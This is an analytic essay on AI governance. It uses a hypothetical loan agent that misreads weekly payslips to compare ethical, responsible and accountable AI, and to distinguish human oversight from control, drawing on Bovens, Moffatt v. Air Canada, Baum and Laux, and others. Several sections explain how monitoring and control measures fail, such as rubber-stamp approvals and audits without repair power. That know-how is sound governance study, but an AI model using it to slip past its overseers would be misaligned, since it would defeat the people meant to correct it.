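The opposite case is a small lender that writes nothing down. Its founder tries the agent on odd payslips, reads every complaint and calls applicants whose refusals look strange. Porter and colleagues describe this kind of responsibility as a virtue, which people take on voluntarily and which is more open-ended than an assigned role. People who have it can catch problems that no checklist mentions. The founder is plainly a responsible person, and in a firm of three, where everyone knows who checks what, the duties may be clear enough without a document.

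This arrangement depends on the founder, however. If the founder falls ill, nobody else has a duty to test the next update, and at 10,000 applications a day one person could check only a small fraction. The lender needs duties that stay in force when people leave, which usually means writing them down. Without records, a refused applicant who asks whether anyone checked the agent has only the founder's word.

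## What accountable AI means

The founder of the small lender may answer a refused applicant's questions or ignore them. Accountability means that somebody is entitled to an answer, and that a bad answer can have consequences. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI have since borrowed this definition. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, had the European Union in mind, but it fits a company just as well.

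### Five forums for one refusal

A forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. When the lender's agent misreads the nurse's weekly payslip and refuses the loan, at least five forums could ask about it, though not all would question the same actor.

| Forum | Who must answer | What the forum might ask | What may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
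| A manager | The head of credit | Why did the tests miss weekly payslips? | A reprimand, or loss of the role |
| The board | The chief executive | Who decided that the agent was ready? | Withdrawal of the agent, or dismissal |
| A regulator | The lender | How often does the agent misread such payslips? | A fine, or a ban on using the agent |
| A court | The lender, perhaps also the provider | Did you take reasonable care? | Compensation |
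| The nurse | The lender | Why did you refuse me? | A fresh decision, a public complaint or a lawsuit |

These forums apply different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The board may be content with an agent that makes money, while the regulator objects to how the agent treats people who are paid weekly.

The nurse is the weakest forum in the table because a refused applicant can question the lender and judge its answer but has little power to impose consequences. Bovens distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information by the possibility of consequences, even if none follow. The forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish, yet they often secure redress because others act on their findings. Similarly, the lender has some reason to answer the nurse well if it knows that a regulator or a court may hear about a bad answer.

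The definition excludes several things that firms call accountability. A lender that publishes its error rates is transparent, but there may be no one entitled to question it about them. Naming an owner for each risk is not enough either, although it goes a long way towards meeting the looser definition in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024), which describes accountability as understanding who is responsible for an AI system's decisions. Bovens regards accountability as one form of control, alongside orders, incentives and laws. A lender that caps loans at a multiple of income is therefore controlling its agent, but without explaining anything to anyone.

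A forum may also have the right to ask questions but lack the information to judge the answers. Suppose an AI system summarises the report on the payslip test, a manager turns the summary into a slide, and the board sees the overall error rate of 1.5% but not the 15% rate for people paid weekly. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this loss of caveats "qualification attrition". Executives can end up approving something on grounds they can no longer see or challenge, even though nobody made an obvious mistake. Hill offers a theory but does not measure how often this happens. In the payslip case, a board can easily guard against it by asking for error rates by type of applicant.

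The person who answers for a decision can have the same trouble. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) describes a recruiter who rates candidates with software she has not been properly trained to use. She can truthfully give her reasons for relying on it, but they should not satisfy anyone, because she does not know that the software is unsuited to the post. The managers who set her time limits and encouraged her to use the software owe the candidate no explanation. The lender's overseers, who have less than half a minute per file, would be in much the same position, so the nurse needs an answer from whoever chose the agent and set the size of the team.

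### Virtue and mechanism

People also call a firm "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens (2010) calls this use accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. The virtue is roughly an actor's willingness to act openly, fairly and responsively, while the mechanism is the actor's relationship with a forum. The virtue is hard to measure because people disagree about what it demands. The word is also easy to use for effect. Bovens cites Melvin Dubnick's count of US congressional bills between 2001 and 2006, which found that 50 to 70 bills in each two-year term had "accountability" in the title and that most of them hardly used the word again.

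The small lender's founder has only the virtue, while a large lender that files every report on time but volunteers nothing might have only the mechanism. Bovens thinks each needs the other, since a forum needs a standard of good conduct to judge by, and the standard is useless if nobody can hold the actor to it. He also describes an "accountability trap", in which officials under constant scrutiny get better at meeting the forum's requirements but not at their work. For example, if the regulator asks only for the overall error rate, the lender can keep reporting 1.5% without fixing the payslip fault.

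*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) adopts Bovens's view of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and sets three conditions for it. The actor must recognise the forum's authority, the forum must be able to question the actor from outside, and the arrangement must limit how the actor uses the power delegated to it. Under the second condition, a firm that answers only to itself is not accountable.

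They then break the relationship into seven questions: what for, about what, who, to whom, according to what, how, and what follows. Their example is a bank that uses AI in granting loans. The bank answers to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm, and the fault is discriminatory data. The customer can request an explanation, and the bank may then revise its decision. The list is useful mainly for finding gaps. In the nurse's case, most of the questions are easy to answer, but "according to what" is not, unless the lender or a regulator has set a limit on misread payslips.

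Novelli and colleagues also list four goals that accountability can serve: holding the actor to standards (compliance), producing a record and explanation of the actor's conduct (report), having the forum examine the actor to test that record and explanation (their sense of oversight), and imposing consequences (enforcement). Policy-makers tend to stress some goals over others. Proactive accountability applies before anything goes wrong and relies on standards and preliminary checks, while reactive accountability follows an event and relies on explanation and enforcement.

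Proactive accountability overlaps with responsible AI. Under Bovens's narrower definition, testing an agent before release is part of accountability only when someone else can demand the results and object to them.

### The case for "accountable" as the label

In *What is Accountable AI?*, Kevin Werbach introduces accountability through a class exercise. MBA students asked to define "responsibility" conclude that a person has obligations to others, that others can evaluate whether the person has met them, and that failure may have consequences. Werbach argues that without accountability, responsibility becomes either a set of principles with nothing to back them up or a compliance routine too rigid for real situations. Accountability connects the reasons for acting well to the steps needed to do so. It also involves measurement, as the related word "accounting" suggests. To be accountable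 for fairness, the lender would choose a measure, set a date for calculating it and name a person who has to defend the result.

Werbach concedes that a company can call itself accountable, ethical or responsible with no real commitment, and that many have. "Accountable" still has a practical advantage over the other two words, because it prompts people to ask "to whom?" If a firm cannot name a forum, its claim is empty. But Werbach uses the word too broadly to enforce this test. *What is Accountable AI?* counts the little voice in a person's head as a form of accountability, so the lender could reply that it answers to its values.

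A firm can also name the wrong forum. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) cites Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane's finding that the World Bank is very accountable to the governments that authorise it but hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. The lender that profits from borrowers trapped in renewal fees could be in the same position. Its shareholders can question, judge and dismiss the executives, but they might ask only whether the product makes money.

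Lechterman concludes that accountability mainly serves to check compliance with settled standards and cannot supply the standards itself. He allows that forums can still expose gross wrongdoing where people disagree about the finer points, and that the habit of giving accounts can help standards form. So Werbach has a good case that "accountable" is the most useful label for a business's promise, provided the business names the forum. The label does not make "ethical" redundant, because the forum still needs an idea of what fair lending is.

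### Whether an AI agent can itself be accountable

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) compares people affected by AI to the English barons of 1215. Magna Carta set up a forum of twenty-five barons, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, with armed force as the sanction. Kun draws three conditions for accountability from this history and from Bovens: the forum can request information about the actor's conduct, discuss it with the actor, and impose a sanction. He thinks that too much of today's AI meets none of them. He adds a last step, updating the AI, because the purpose of reviewing past conduct is to improve what happens next.

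The lender's agent does fairly well on information. Kun's example of failure is a Houston school district that rated its teachers with proprietary software, and neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. An agent built on a language model can leave a log of every document it opened and every tool it used, so the lender could find the step where the agent treated a week's pay as a month's. The log is better evidence than the agent's own explanation, since a language model can produce a fluent justification for either decision.

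Discussion is possible up to a point. If the nurse writes back that the payslip covers one week, the agent can recalculate. This improves on software that only returns a score, and Kun notes that work on AI accountability often leaves out the discussion step. But if the nurse asks why nobody tested weekly payslips, only the lender's staff can give an answer that binds the lender.

The condition of sanction is harder to meet. Lechterman reports the view of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can modify or delete it. By that test, a thermostat would be accountable too. Kun's test is stricter, because a sanction must compel the actor to take part in the process and accept the judgement. A regulator cannot compel the agent to hand over its logs, since the lender holds them and decides whether to pay for a repair. In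 Kun's fuller definition, the forum questions a responsible party about the AI. On that reading, AI can be accountable only through the people and firms that build and run it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

This happened in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the website, which stated that the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and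 said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the two sides never agreed on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The airline did not explain this argument, but tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". Air Canada also pointed to the correct information on the linked page, terms in its tariff, and a $200 coupon it had offered.

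The Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. The tribunal rejected the tariff argument because the airline never submitted the terms. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. Damages calculated from the tribunal's own fare figures come to $670.88, so two addition errors seem to have reduced the damages by $20.

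The claim did not depend on finding an employee who had approved the chatbot's answer, and the decision identifies none. Nor did it depend on an explanation of how the chatbot worked, about which the airline provided no information. Bovens calls this the corporate strategy, in which the forum turns to the organisation without sorting out which of its members did what. The complaint alone was enough to make the airline plan an update, but compensation required a forum with the power to order it.

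The decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, considered it an incremental step from earlier law on liability for pre-programmed tools. The decision also rests on negligence, and leaves open whether a firm would be liable if it had tested its chatbot carefully and still misled someone. The nurse would have a harder case to prove than Moffatt, who had a screenshot of the false statement, because a refused applicant usually sees only the refusal.

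### Too late, or too cheap

One objection to relying on accountability is that it comes after the harm. The Houston teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the software, and Kun contrasts that delay with how fast firms can build and release AI. At 150 misread payslips a day, the lender's agent would misread 37,500 in a year of 250 working days and 375,000 in a decade.

Bovens replies that actors who expect questions change their conduct beforehand. Forums can also ask their questions early. Parliamentary committees may require ministers to justify their positions before European meetings, and a board can require the head of credit to defend the agent before its release. Kun's example of accountability done well, an audit of the hiring company pymetrics, worked on a short cycle. The auditors examined whether the company's fairness tests did what it claimed, and agreed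 to give it 30 days to deal with any negative finding before they published. However, the company had cooperated, and Kun passes on a warning that powerful firms can use audits merely to appear accountable.

These replies answer much of the objection, but they fail where the actor does not expect anyone to notice, and they do not help a family that has already lost a house because it was refused a loan. A lender that relied on accountability alone would discover its faults through the harm they did to its first few thousand applicants.

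The other objection is that a firm can treat penalties as a cost of business. Suppose every misread payslip leads to a wrongful refusal, and 1% of those applicants sue and win as much as Moffatt did. The lender would pay about $305,000 a year. Reading all 1,000 weekly payslips a day, at six minutes each, would take 12 or 13 employees and cost about $750,000 a year at $60,000 each. Leaving aside the profit lost on good loans, paying the claims is cheaper for the lender. If 3% sued and won, it would pay about $914,000, and checking the payslips would be cheaper.

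So the objection is sound wherever few people complain or the sums are small, and both are likely when applicants cannot see why the agent refused them. Customers will not hold the lender accountable instead. Kun criticises Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato for proposing that developers release AI freely and let dissatisfied customers punish them. He likens this to the king telling the barons to leave England if they think he plunders too much. Refused applicants have even less leverage than the barons, because the lender has already turned their business away.

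But a forum can do more than impose a financial penalty. Bovens includes disciplinary measures, public disgrace and the power to block a decision among the possible consequences, and some of these fall on individuals, who cannot pass them on to shareholders. *What is Accountable AI?* mentions the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used facial recognition poorly to try to catch shoplifters. The Federal Trade Commission banned the company from using the technology this way for five years and required it to destroy data. If a regulator did the same to the lender, the lender could not just pay the claims and carry on.

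## How oversight differs from control

Oversight and control can each exist without the other, although policies on ethical, responsible and accountable AI often promise "human oversight and control" as if it were one thing. The lender's overseers could watch the agent without being able to change anything it does, and a limit on loan size could constrain the agent while nobody watches. Management scholars ran into the same confusion when they tried to describe what boards of directors do.

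### What a board can and cannot do

In *Differentiating Control, Monitoring and Oversight* (2017), Cullen and Brennan studied investment funds, whose boards carry legal responsibility but have little power. A financial firm called the promoter designs and launches the fund, chooses its directors and usually has one of its own divisions invest the money. The fund typically has no employees. Cullen and Brennan held 25 interviews with 21 directors in 2009 and 2010, mostly about funds based in Ireland, then tested their interpretation in a six-hour discussion with six of the directors.

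Earlier researchers had assumed that such boards control, monitor or oversee their funds, and most had used two or all three words for the same job. But none of the directors described their own role as control, and one objected that the word "suggests we have more power than we do". The promoter decided whether to merge or close a fund, and the board ratified the decision afterwards.

The directors used "monitor" and "oversee" loosely, so Cullen and Brennan distinguished the terms themselves, by whether a party observes the work directly and whether it can act directly on what it sees. A party that does both has control, and one that observes directly without acting is monitoring. Overseers observe at a distance, through reports, and can change something only through another party. Shareholders are an exception because they also observe at a distance but can act directly by withdrawing their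 money.

By this test, a team at the lender oversees the agent but does not control it if the team reads a daily report and has to ask the provider for any change. If the lender gives the team a stop button and a live view of the agent's work, the team also controls the agent.

These categories come from one unusual kind of board, and the researchers admit that they are ideal types that overlap in practice. The study is more useful as a warning that approval can be poor evidence of control, because the fund directors approved decisions that somebody else had in effect already made. By contrast, the economist Edward Herman, whose 1981 definition the study quotes, described control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", and counted a veto over appointments as a power to constrain. But the holder of a veto must be able to refuse and to enforce the refusal,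 and one director thought that in practice no board could remove a promoter from its own fund.

### Preventing failures and finding them

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use the same definition and sort ways of supervising AI mainly by when they work. Control is operational, meaning that it acts on the system or on how staff run it, and it aims to prevent failures before or during use. Oversight comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. A rule that blocks any loan above four times the applicant's income is control, while a monthly review of refusals is oversight, as is a regulator's power to fine the lender.

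Control requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. Oversight requires the ability to detect failures, which firms can easily assume they have. Unless the lender's reviewers see the payslip as well as the monthly income the agent calculated, they cannot tell that the agent mistook the nurse's weekly pay for a month's.

Oversight cannprevent a failure unless someone also has control. Manheim and Homewood give the examples of software that alerts a person to unusual behaviour and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its release. In both cases someone still has to stop the system or repair the fault. Without that power, oversight can at most directly correct the outcome afterwards. A bank that notices a fraudulent payment in time can reverse it. A lender can also reverse a wrongful refusal, but by then the applicant may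 have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere.

For cases where nothing better is available, they suggest a rough measure of how well supervision works. It multiplies the share of cases that reviewers cover by the share of failures they detect there and the share of those that the firm remedies. Suppose the lender's ten overseers spend all their time auditing past decisions. At six minutes a file they can read 800 of each day's 10,000 applications, or 8%. If they notice 80% of the misread payslips in those files, and the lender corrects 90% of the decisions they report, the audit repairs

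0.08 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 5.8%

of the errors. The agent misreads 750 payslips in a five-day week, so the audit would help 43 people. The auditors would also have seen the same fault 48 times, though, which is ample reason to repair the agent, and a repair would help everyone who is paid weekly. Most of the audit's value therefore depends on whether anyone can make that repair.

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose reviews had little such effect. For three months, the tutors read anonymised chats between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on at least five conversations a week. Their comments led to only one update, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes. A redesigned interface let the tutors choose which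 conversations to read and share what they found. This made the task less dull and less lonely, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common such doubt is, but its cause is fairly clear, and an auditor at the lender whose reports changed nothing would have the same reason for it.

### A gate or a switch

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) starts from a person's causal role in a decision. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop if they stand outside a process that produces decisions by default, but can intervene to prevent, change or override a decision, or to stop the process. The paper compares the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

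The difference is clear when the employee goes home early. If every loan decision needs the employee's signature, no applicant gets a decision, but if the employee only has a chance to object, all 10,000 decisions go out.

An influential scale of automation from 2000 does not mark this difference. At level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Baum and Laux point out that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, although they look like neighbouring steps towards more automation.

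They then define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to consciously monitor a process and intervene if necessary, and who is in a position to do so, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. They leave the question of how much reduction is substantial to other work. An overseer is thus a human on the loop who also has the necessary training, information and authority.

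A person can therefore be required to approve every decision without overseeing any of them. With less than half a minute for each file, the lender's team could sign all 10,000 decisions without judging any. No loan could go ahead without a signature, but the agent's errors would reach applicants just as they would without the team.

Mandatory approval is compatible with oversight, but it guarantees only that a person was present. An employee who signs 80 decisions a day, reads every file and sends back the bad ones surely reduces risk, even though nothing proceeds without them. Baum and Laux can explain this by saying that the employee is part of the process when they sign and its overseer when they step back and check it. They allow one person to do both but regard it as a hazard, because people who help to run a process may have an interest in its output and tend to lose their critical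 distance from it.

A person who only oversees a system can also gradually lose critical distance. One of their examples is a clinician who supervises a system that predicts emergencies in intensive care. After long use, the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger depends on the system's predictions, even when the clinician overrides an alert. A loan officer who had learned from the agent's scores what a risky applicant looks like would be a similarly weak check on those scores.

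Switches also differ in timing. Live overseers can stop a decision before it takes effect, while delayed overseers review past decisions and can only change later ones. If the lender holds each day's decisions until the evening so that an employee can look through them, the oversight is still live because the decisions have not yet taken effect. Baum and Laux also count it as live oversight when a firm releases a batch only after such a review, but if the employee has to release the batch, then by their definition the employee is a gate rather than a switch.

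People can also oversee an agent in advance by setting limits on what it may do, which may be the only practical way when it acts too fast or too often for anyone to follow. Baum and Laux count such limits as oversight only if they govern a system in operation, they suit a particular use, and people can revise them after inspecting the results. Without these conditions, every engineer would be an overseer, because every design choice limits what a system does later. A cap that the provider builds in and nobody can revisit is part of the design.

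### Control as getting what you set out to get

A person can have a working stop button and still not get the results they want. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not certain to happen anyway, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and the winner of a fair lottery did not control the draw, because they could not win reliably.

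On this definition, control depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A delivery company can control whether parcels arrive on time by setting its drivers' routes and schedules, and sometimes offering a bonus for meeting a target, without controlling how they steer. Similarly, a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without directing each sheep.

Chin and colleagues express this with a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" if the system *s* reliably achieves the goal *g*. A system can include staff, rules and incentives as well as machines. A person or firm controls *g* if at least one system available to them gives "yes". The same firm may control one goal but not another, even if one goal serves the other. The lender might reliably keep defaults below 5% by moving its cutoff, but have no way to make the agent read payslips correctly. The provider can retrain the model, so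 it may control whether payslips are read correctly but not the default rate, and the nurse controls neither.

Achieving a goal reliably requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening that has enough capacity to counter disturbances and runs often enough for that goal. A thermostat that measured the temperature once a year could not keep a room comfortable, however powerful the heating. A weekly audit may be frequent enough to keep the yearly gap in approval rates between two groups within a limit, but it comes too late to prevent an individual applicant from being wrongly refused.

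This definition helps expose empty forms of control, such as a stop button that nobody knows when to press. It is less helpful for judging a business's promise. The lender that relies on renewal fees has excellent control in this sense, because it sets an attainable goal and reliably achieves it at its borrowers' expense. Chin and colleagues also let the standard for reliability depend on the context and the people who set the goal. A lender could therefore claim to be in control by choosing an easy goal, unless it had to state its goal and acceptable failure rate beforehand.

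A lender could control its losses with an agent that no employee can stop. So this sense of control cannot replace the more familiar one, the power to set, constrain, change or stop what a system does. A firm that promises "human control" should say whether it means control of the agent or of the results.

### Live monitoring, and where the system ends

The accounts conflict most over live monitoring. Suppose an employee watches the agent's decisions on a screen and can stop any of them before the applicant hears. Cullen and Brennan call this control because the employee observes and acts directly, and in their account overseers cannot act directly. Baum and Laux call it oversight if the employee is properly prepared, because they require overseers to be able to intervene. Their conditions for oversight are nearly opposite partly because Cullen and Brennan describe a role that people with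 little power actually had, while Baum and Laux set out what a role must include to protect anyone.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) agree with Baum and Laux. They count halting, modifying or overriding individual outputs before harm occurs as part of real-time oversight, and they model oversight as a control loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Their agreement is weak evidence of a wider consensus, because Baum and Laux are both among the paper's many authors.

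Manheim and Homewood are inconsistent on this point. They class real-time work as control, but they also describe "active oversight", in which people monitor a system in real time and step in or fix what goes wrong. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is to call the monitoring oversight and the intervention control. The employee at the screen then does both, perhaps seconds apart. This fits Manheim and Homewood's claim that preventive oversight needs control, and the demand that an overseer be able to intervene. Worthwhile oversight so defined includes enough control to act on what the overseer finds. Control does not need oversight in the same way, since a cap on loans works even when nobody is monitoring the system.

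Even when people agree on definitions, they can classify the same job differently depending on where they think the system ends. Manheim and Homewood describe an automated production line with a human inspector who rejects faulty products. If the line and the inspection are separate systems, the inspector oversees the line from outside. If the factory's machines and people form a single system, the inspector is a human in the loop.

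The lender could do the same with an employee who checks the agent's proposed decisions before they go out. If the process is defined as "the agent assesses an application", the employee is outside it, because the assessment is complete before the employee sees it. Defining the process as "the lender answers an applicant" makes the employee one of its steps. Baum and Laux accept that their categories depend on this choice. They describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but chooses its own route unless the driver objects. It also brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, though a person may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand. The same driver could be a gate for lane changes, a live switch for the route and an overseer in advance for emergency braking.

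Manheim and Homewood regard where to draw the boundary as a management decision, but it can affect how the firm runs the system. At the lender, it could affect staffing. If the lender counts the employee as part of the process, it will see that somebody else must oversee the agent and the employee together. If it counts the employee as the overseer, it may conclude that it needs no more oversight, even if the employee signs everything.

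Gaube and colleagues reduce this risk by assigning roles rather than people to two layers, one that does the task and one that oversees it. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans belongs to the first layer, and also to the second when overriding the tool's mistakes. They also recommend more distant oversight, for example by developers who look for patterns across many cases and by compliance officers. When they tried their template on a hiring system, they wrote down who did what and found that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other.

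The lender can have a good reason for choosing where the process ends, even though there is no true boundary to discover. The refusal harms the nurse when it takes effect, so it makes sense to end the process there. Everyone whose contribution is needed before that point is then part of the process, whatever their job title, and the lender can ask who is able to check all of it.

### Four ways to supervise the loan agent

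The lender might require an employee's signature on every decision, or give employees a fixed time to veto each one. It could instead audit past decisions every week or set limits for the agent beforehand. The main accounts classify these arrangements differently.

| Arrangement | Manheim and Homewood | Baum and Laux | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee must sign every decision | Control, though it may be a mere formality | A gate, and not oversight by itself | Control, if the checks reliably achieve the lender's goal |
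| Decisions go out after two hours unless an employee objects | Control, or "active oversight" | A live switch | Control, if employees find enough of the errors in time |
| Employees audit past decisions every week | Oversight | A delayed switch | Possibly control of long-run rates, but not of single decisions |
| The lender sets limits and revises them | Control | A switch set in advance | Control, if the lender also checks that the limits work |

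The effect of mandatory signatures, which look like the strictest arrangement, depends on how much time employees spend on each file. If the ten employees read each file properly, they can release 800 decisions a day, and the other 9,200 applicants join a queue. The lender would soon press them to sign faster. The arrangement would then become what Manheim and Homewood call a "veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automated process.

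With a veto window, applicants do not have to wait, but any error that nobody catches goes out. If the same ten employees read a random 800 files within the time allowed, they would see only about 12 of the day's 150 misread payslips. The other 138 would go out unchecked. The team could do much better by reading refusals first, or files with unusual documents, as long as it does not rely on the agent alone to identify the unusual documents.

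The weekly audit happens too late to stop any of the 150, but it gives employees time to compare cases and notice that the errors involve the same kind of payslip. Like the tutors' reviews, it is weak because it depends on somebody else to act. Under Baum and Laux's definition, auditors who can only write reports are not overseers because they cannot intervene, but Cullen and Brennan would regard them as typical overseers.

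Limits set beforehand apply to all 10,000 applications, however fast the agent works. For example, the lender could forbid the agent to refuse anyone whose income it estimates at less than half of what they stated. This rule would have stopped the nurse's refusal, since the agent's estimate was less than a quarter of the real figure. It would also stop the agent from refusing people who had exaggerated their income, so an employee would have to look at those cases. A limit covers only the kinds of error somebody anticipated, so the lender still needs the audit to find the others.

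Once the audit has found the fault, the lender can require a signature where it is most useful. It could have an employee confirm the pay period on each of the 1,000 weekly payslips that arrive in a day, and leave the rest of the decision to the agent. A tenth of the applications would then need the employee's confirmation before they could proceed. Thirty seconds is long enough to check a pay period, so the day's checks would take a little over eight hours, or about one person's working day.

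## Whether the three labels ask for the same human control

The lender can decide which payslips an employee must confirm without choosing whether to call its agent ethical, responsible or accountable. But companies usually promise human control under one of these labels. Unless the labels mean the same thing, two firms that promise it under different labels may be offering their customers different things.

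### How writers and companies use the labels

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024) looked for an agreed definition of "responsible AI". In December 2021 they searched four research databases for papers from 2020 and 2021 that mentioned AI or a related method, privacy, and at least one word beginning with "ethic", "explain" or "trust". They kept 254 of the 10,313 results. Only five of these set out what "responsible AI" consists of, and all five included fairness, accountability and transparency. Elsewhere, authors often used the term interchangeably with "ethical AI" or "trustworthy AI".

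The low count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers did not search for the word "responsible" and may have missed papers that define the term without discussing privacy. The finding that the terms are used interchangeably is better supported, because Deng and colleagues also found that most earlier reviews group topics such as fairness and explainability under one umbrella term, which may be any of the three that Göllner and colleagues encountered.

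Göllner and colleagues then proposed their own definition, in which responsible AI is human-centred and earns users' trust by deciding ethically, explaining its decisions and keeping users' data private and secure. Deciding ethically includes being fair and accountable, so the definition puts both "ethical" and "accountable" inside "responsible", but it does not mention anyone who has a duty. Its protections are also for "users", although according to one of the studies they reviewed, the general public "are subject to AI" rather than users of it. The nurse whose payslip the agent misread was subject to AI in this sense.

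Other writers group the terms differently. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) describes several frameworks. Some make responsibility and ethics conditions of trustworthiness, one makes building trust part of responsible AI, and others list responsibility and trust as principles of ethical AI.

Trade writing divides the labels more neatly. TechTarget compares ethical AI to a company's vision and responsible AI to the playbook for achieving it. Zhang and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between saying what AI should do and planning how to get there. This division explains why a firm might need both, but it leaves no separate place for accountability, which TechTarget includes in responsible AI. The same article recommends a RACI matrix, a common project chart that shows who is responsible, accountable,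 consulted and informed. The responsible person usually does the work, and the accountable person answers for the result. Managers who use "responsible" and "accountable" as synonyms may therefore already separate them when they divide up a project.

Companies' vocabulary also changes over time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. The article that used such words most announced the appointment of an executive who had previously had one in their job title. Mentions of "responsible" rose from 5 in 2022 to 50 in 2023, then fell to 28 in 2024. Mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024.

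These are raw counts, so some of the rise may reflect more publishing. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in ethics washing, but word counts cannot establish that without evidence of the company's conduct.

In *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted 184 uses of "safety" and related words, 12 of "responsible" and 7 of "accountability" in technical documents from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The last figure includes words like "account", which shows another limit of word counts. Their review of company websites is more informative. Neither these three developers nor xAI said which employee, manager or director was accountable for responsible AI.

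### Banning the words

People who use a word differently can seem to disagree when they do not. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), borrows an example from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

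Chalmers offers a test for harder cases. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a remaining disagreement whose resolution would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word, and if they cannot, it was probably verbal. The exception is when the disputed word is so basic that the language has no other way to state the issue, as might happen with "good" in a language with only one moral term.

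Suppose the head of credit says that the lender's AI agent is responsible, and the compliance officer disagrees. They then restate their views without using the word "responsible". The head of credit says that the agent's decisions are fair, and the compliance officer says that nobody has the job of testing updates. If each accepts the other's statement and they agree on what to do next, their dispute was only about the word. But they may still disagree about whether the lender can keep using the agent before assigning someone to test updates. That would be a substantive dispute, which no definition of "responsible" could settle.

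The same test applies to the experts' preferences among the labels. The two specialists at Northeastern University favoured "responsible", while the Wharton essay favours "accountable". Both positions are probably compatible with the view that institutions should have duties and that somebody should be able to enforce them. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which word will get firms to act.

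That disagreement can still matter. Sundell and Plunkett argue in *Metalinguistic Negotiation* that people in many debates are negotiating how to use a word or which concept to use. Chalmers also accepts that words matter in laws and contracts, and when they convey approval or blame. If the lender writes "responsible AI" into its loan agreements, a court may have to decide what the lender promised. The word "responsible" also makes the lender sound trustworthy before anyone has checked whether it is.

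Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, objects that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, do not cover every merely verbal dispute. This is a reason to check the labels more practically, by asking whether a lender that fails one needs a different fix from a lender that fails another.

### Three lenders and their repairs

Three imaginary lenders, Ash, Birch and Cedar, each meet one label and fail the other two.

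The lending agent Ash bought is ethical, but neither responsible nor accountable. The provider obtained the training records lawfully, and the agent treats social groups fairly and lends only what people can repay. But it isn't responsible AI, because nobody at Ash has a duty to check it and an update could ruin it without anyone noticing. Nor is it accountable, since Ash ignores letters from refused applicants and no regulator or court has power over its loans.

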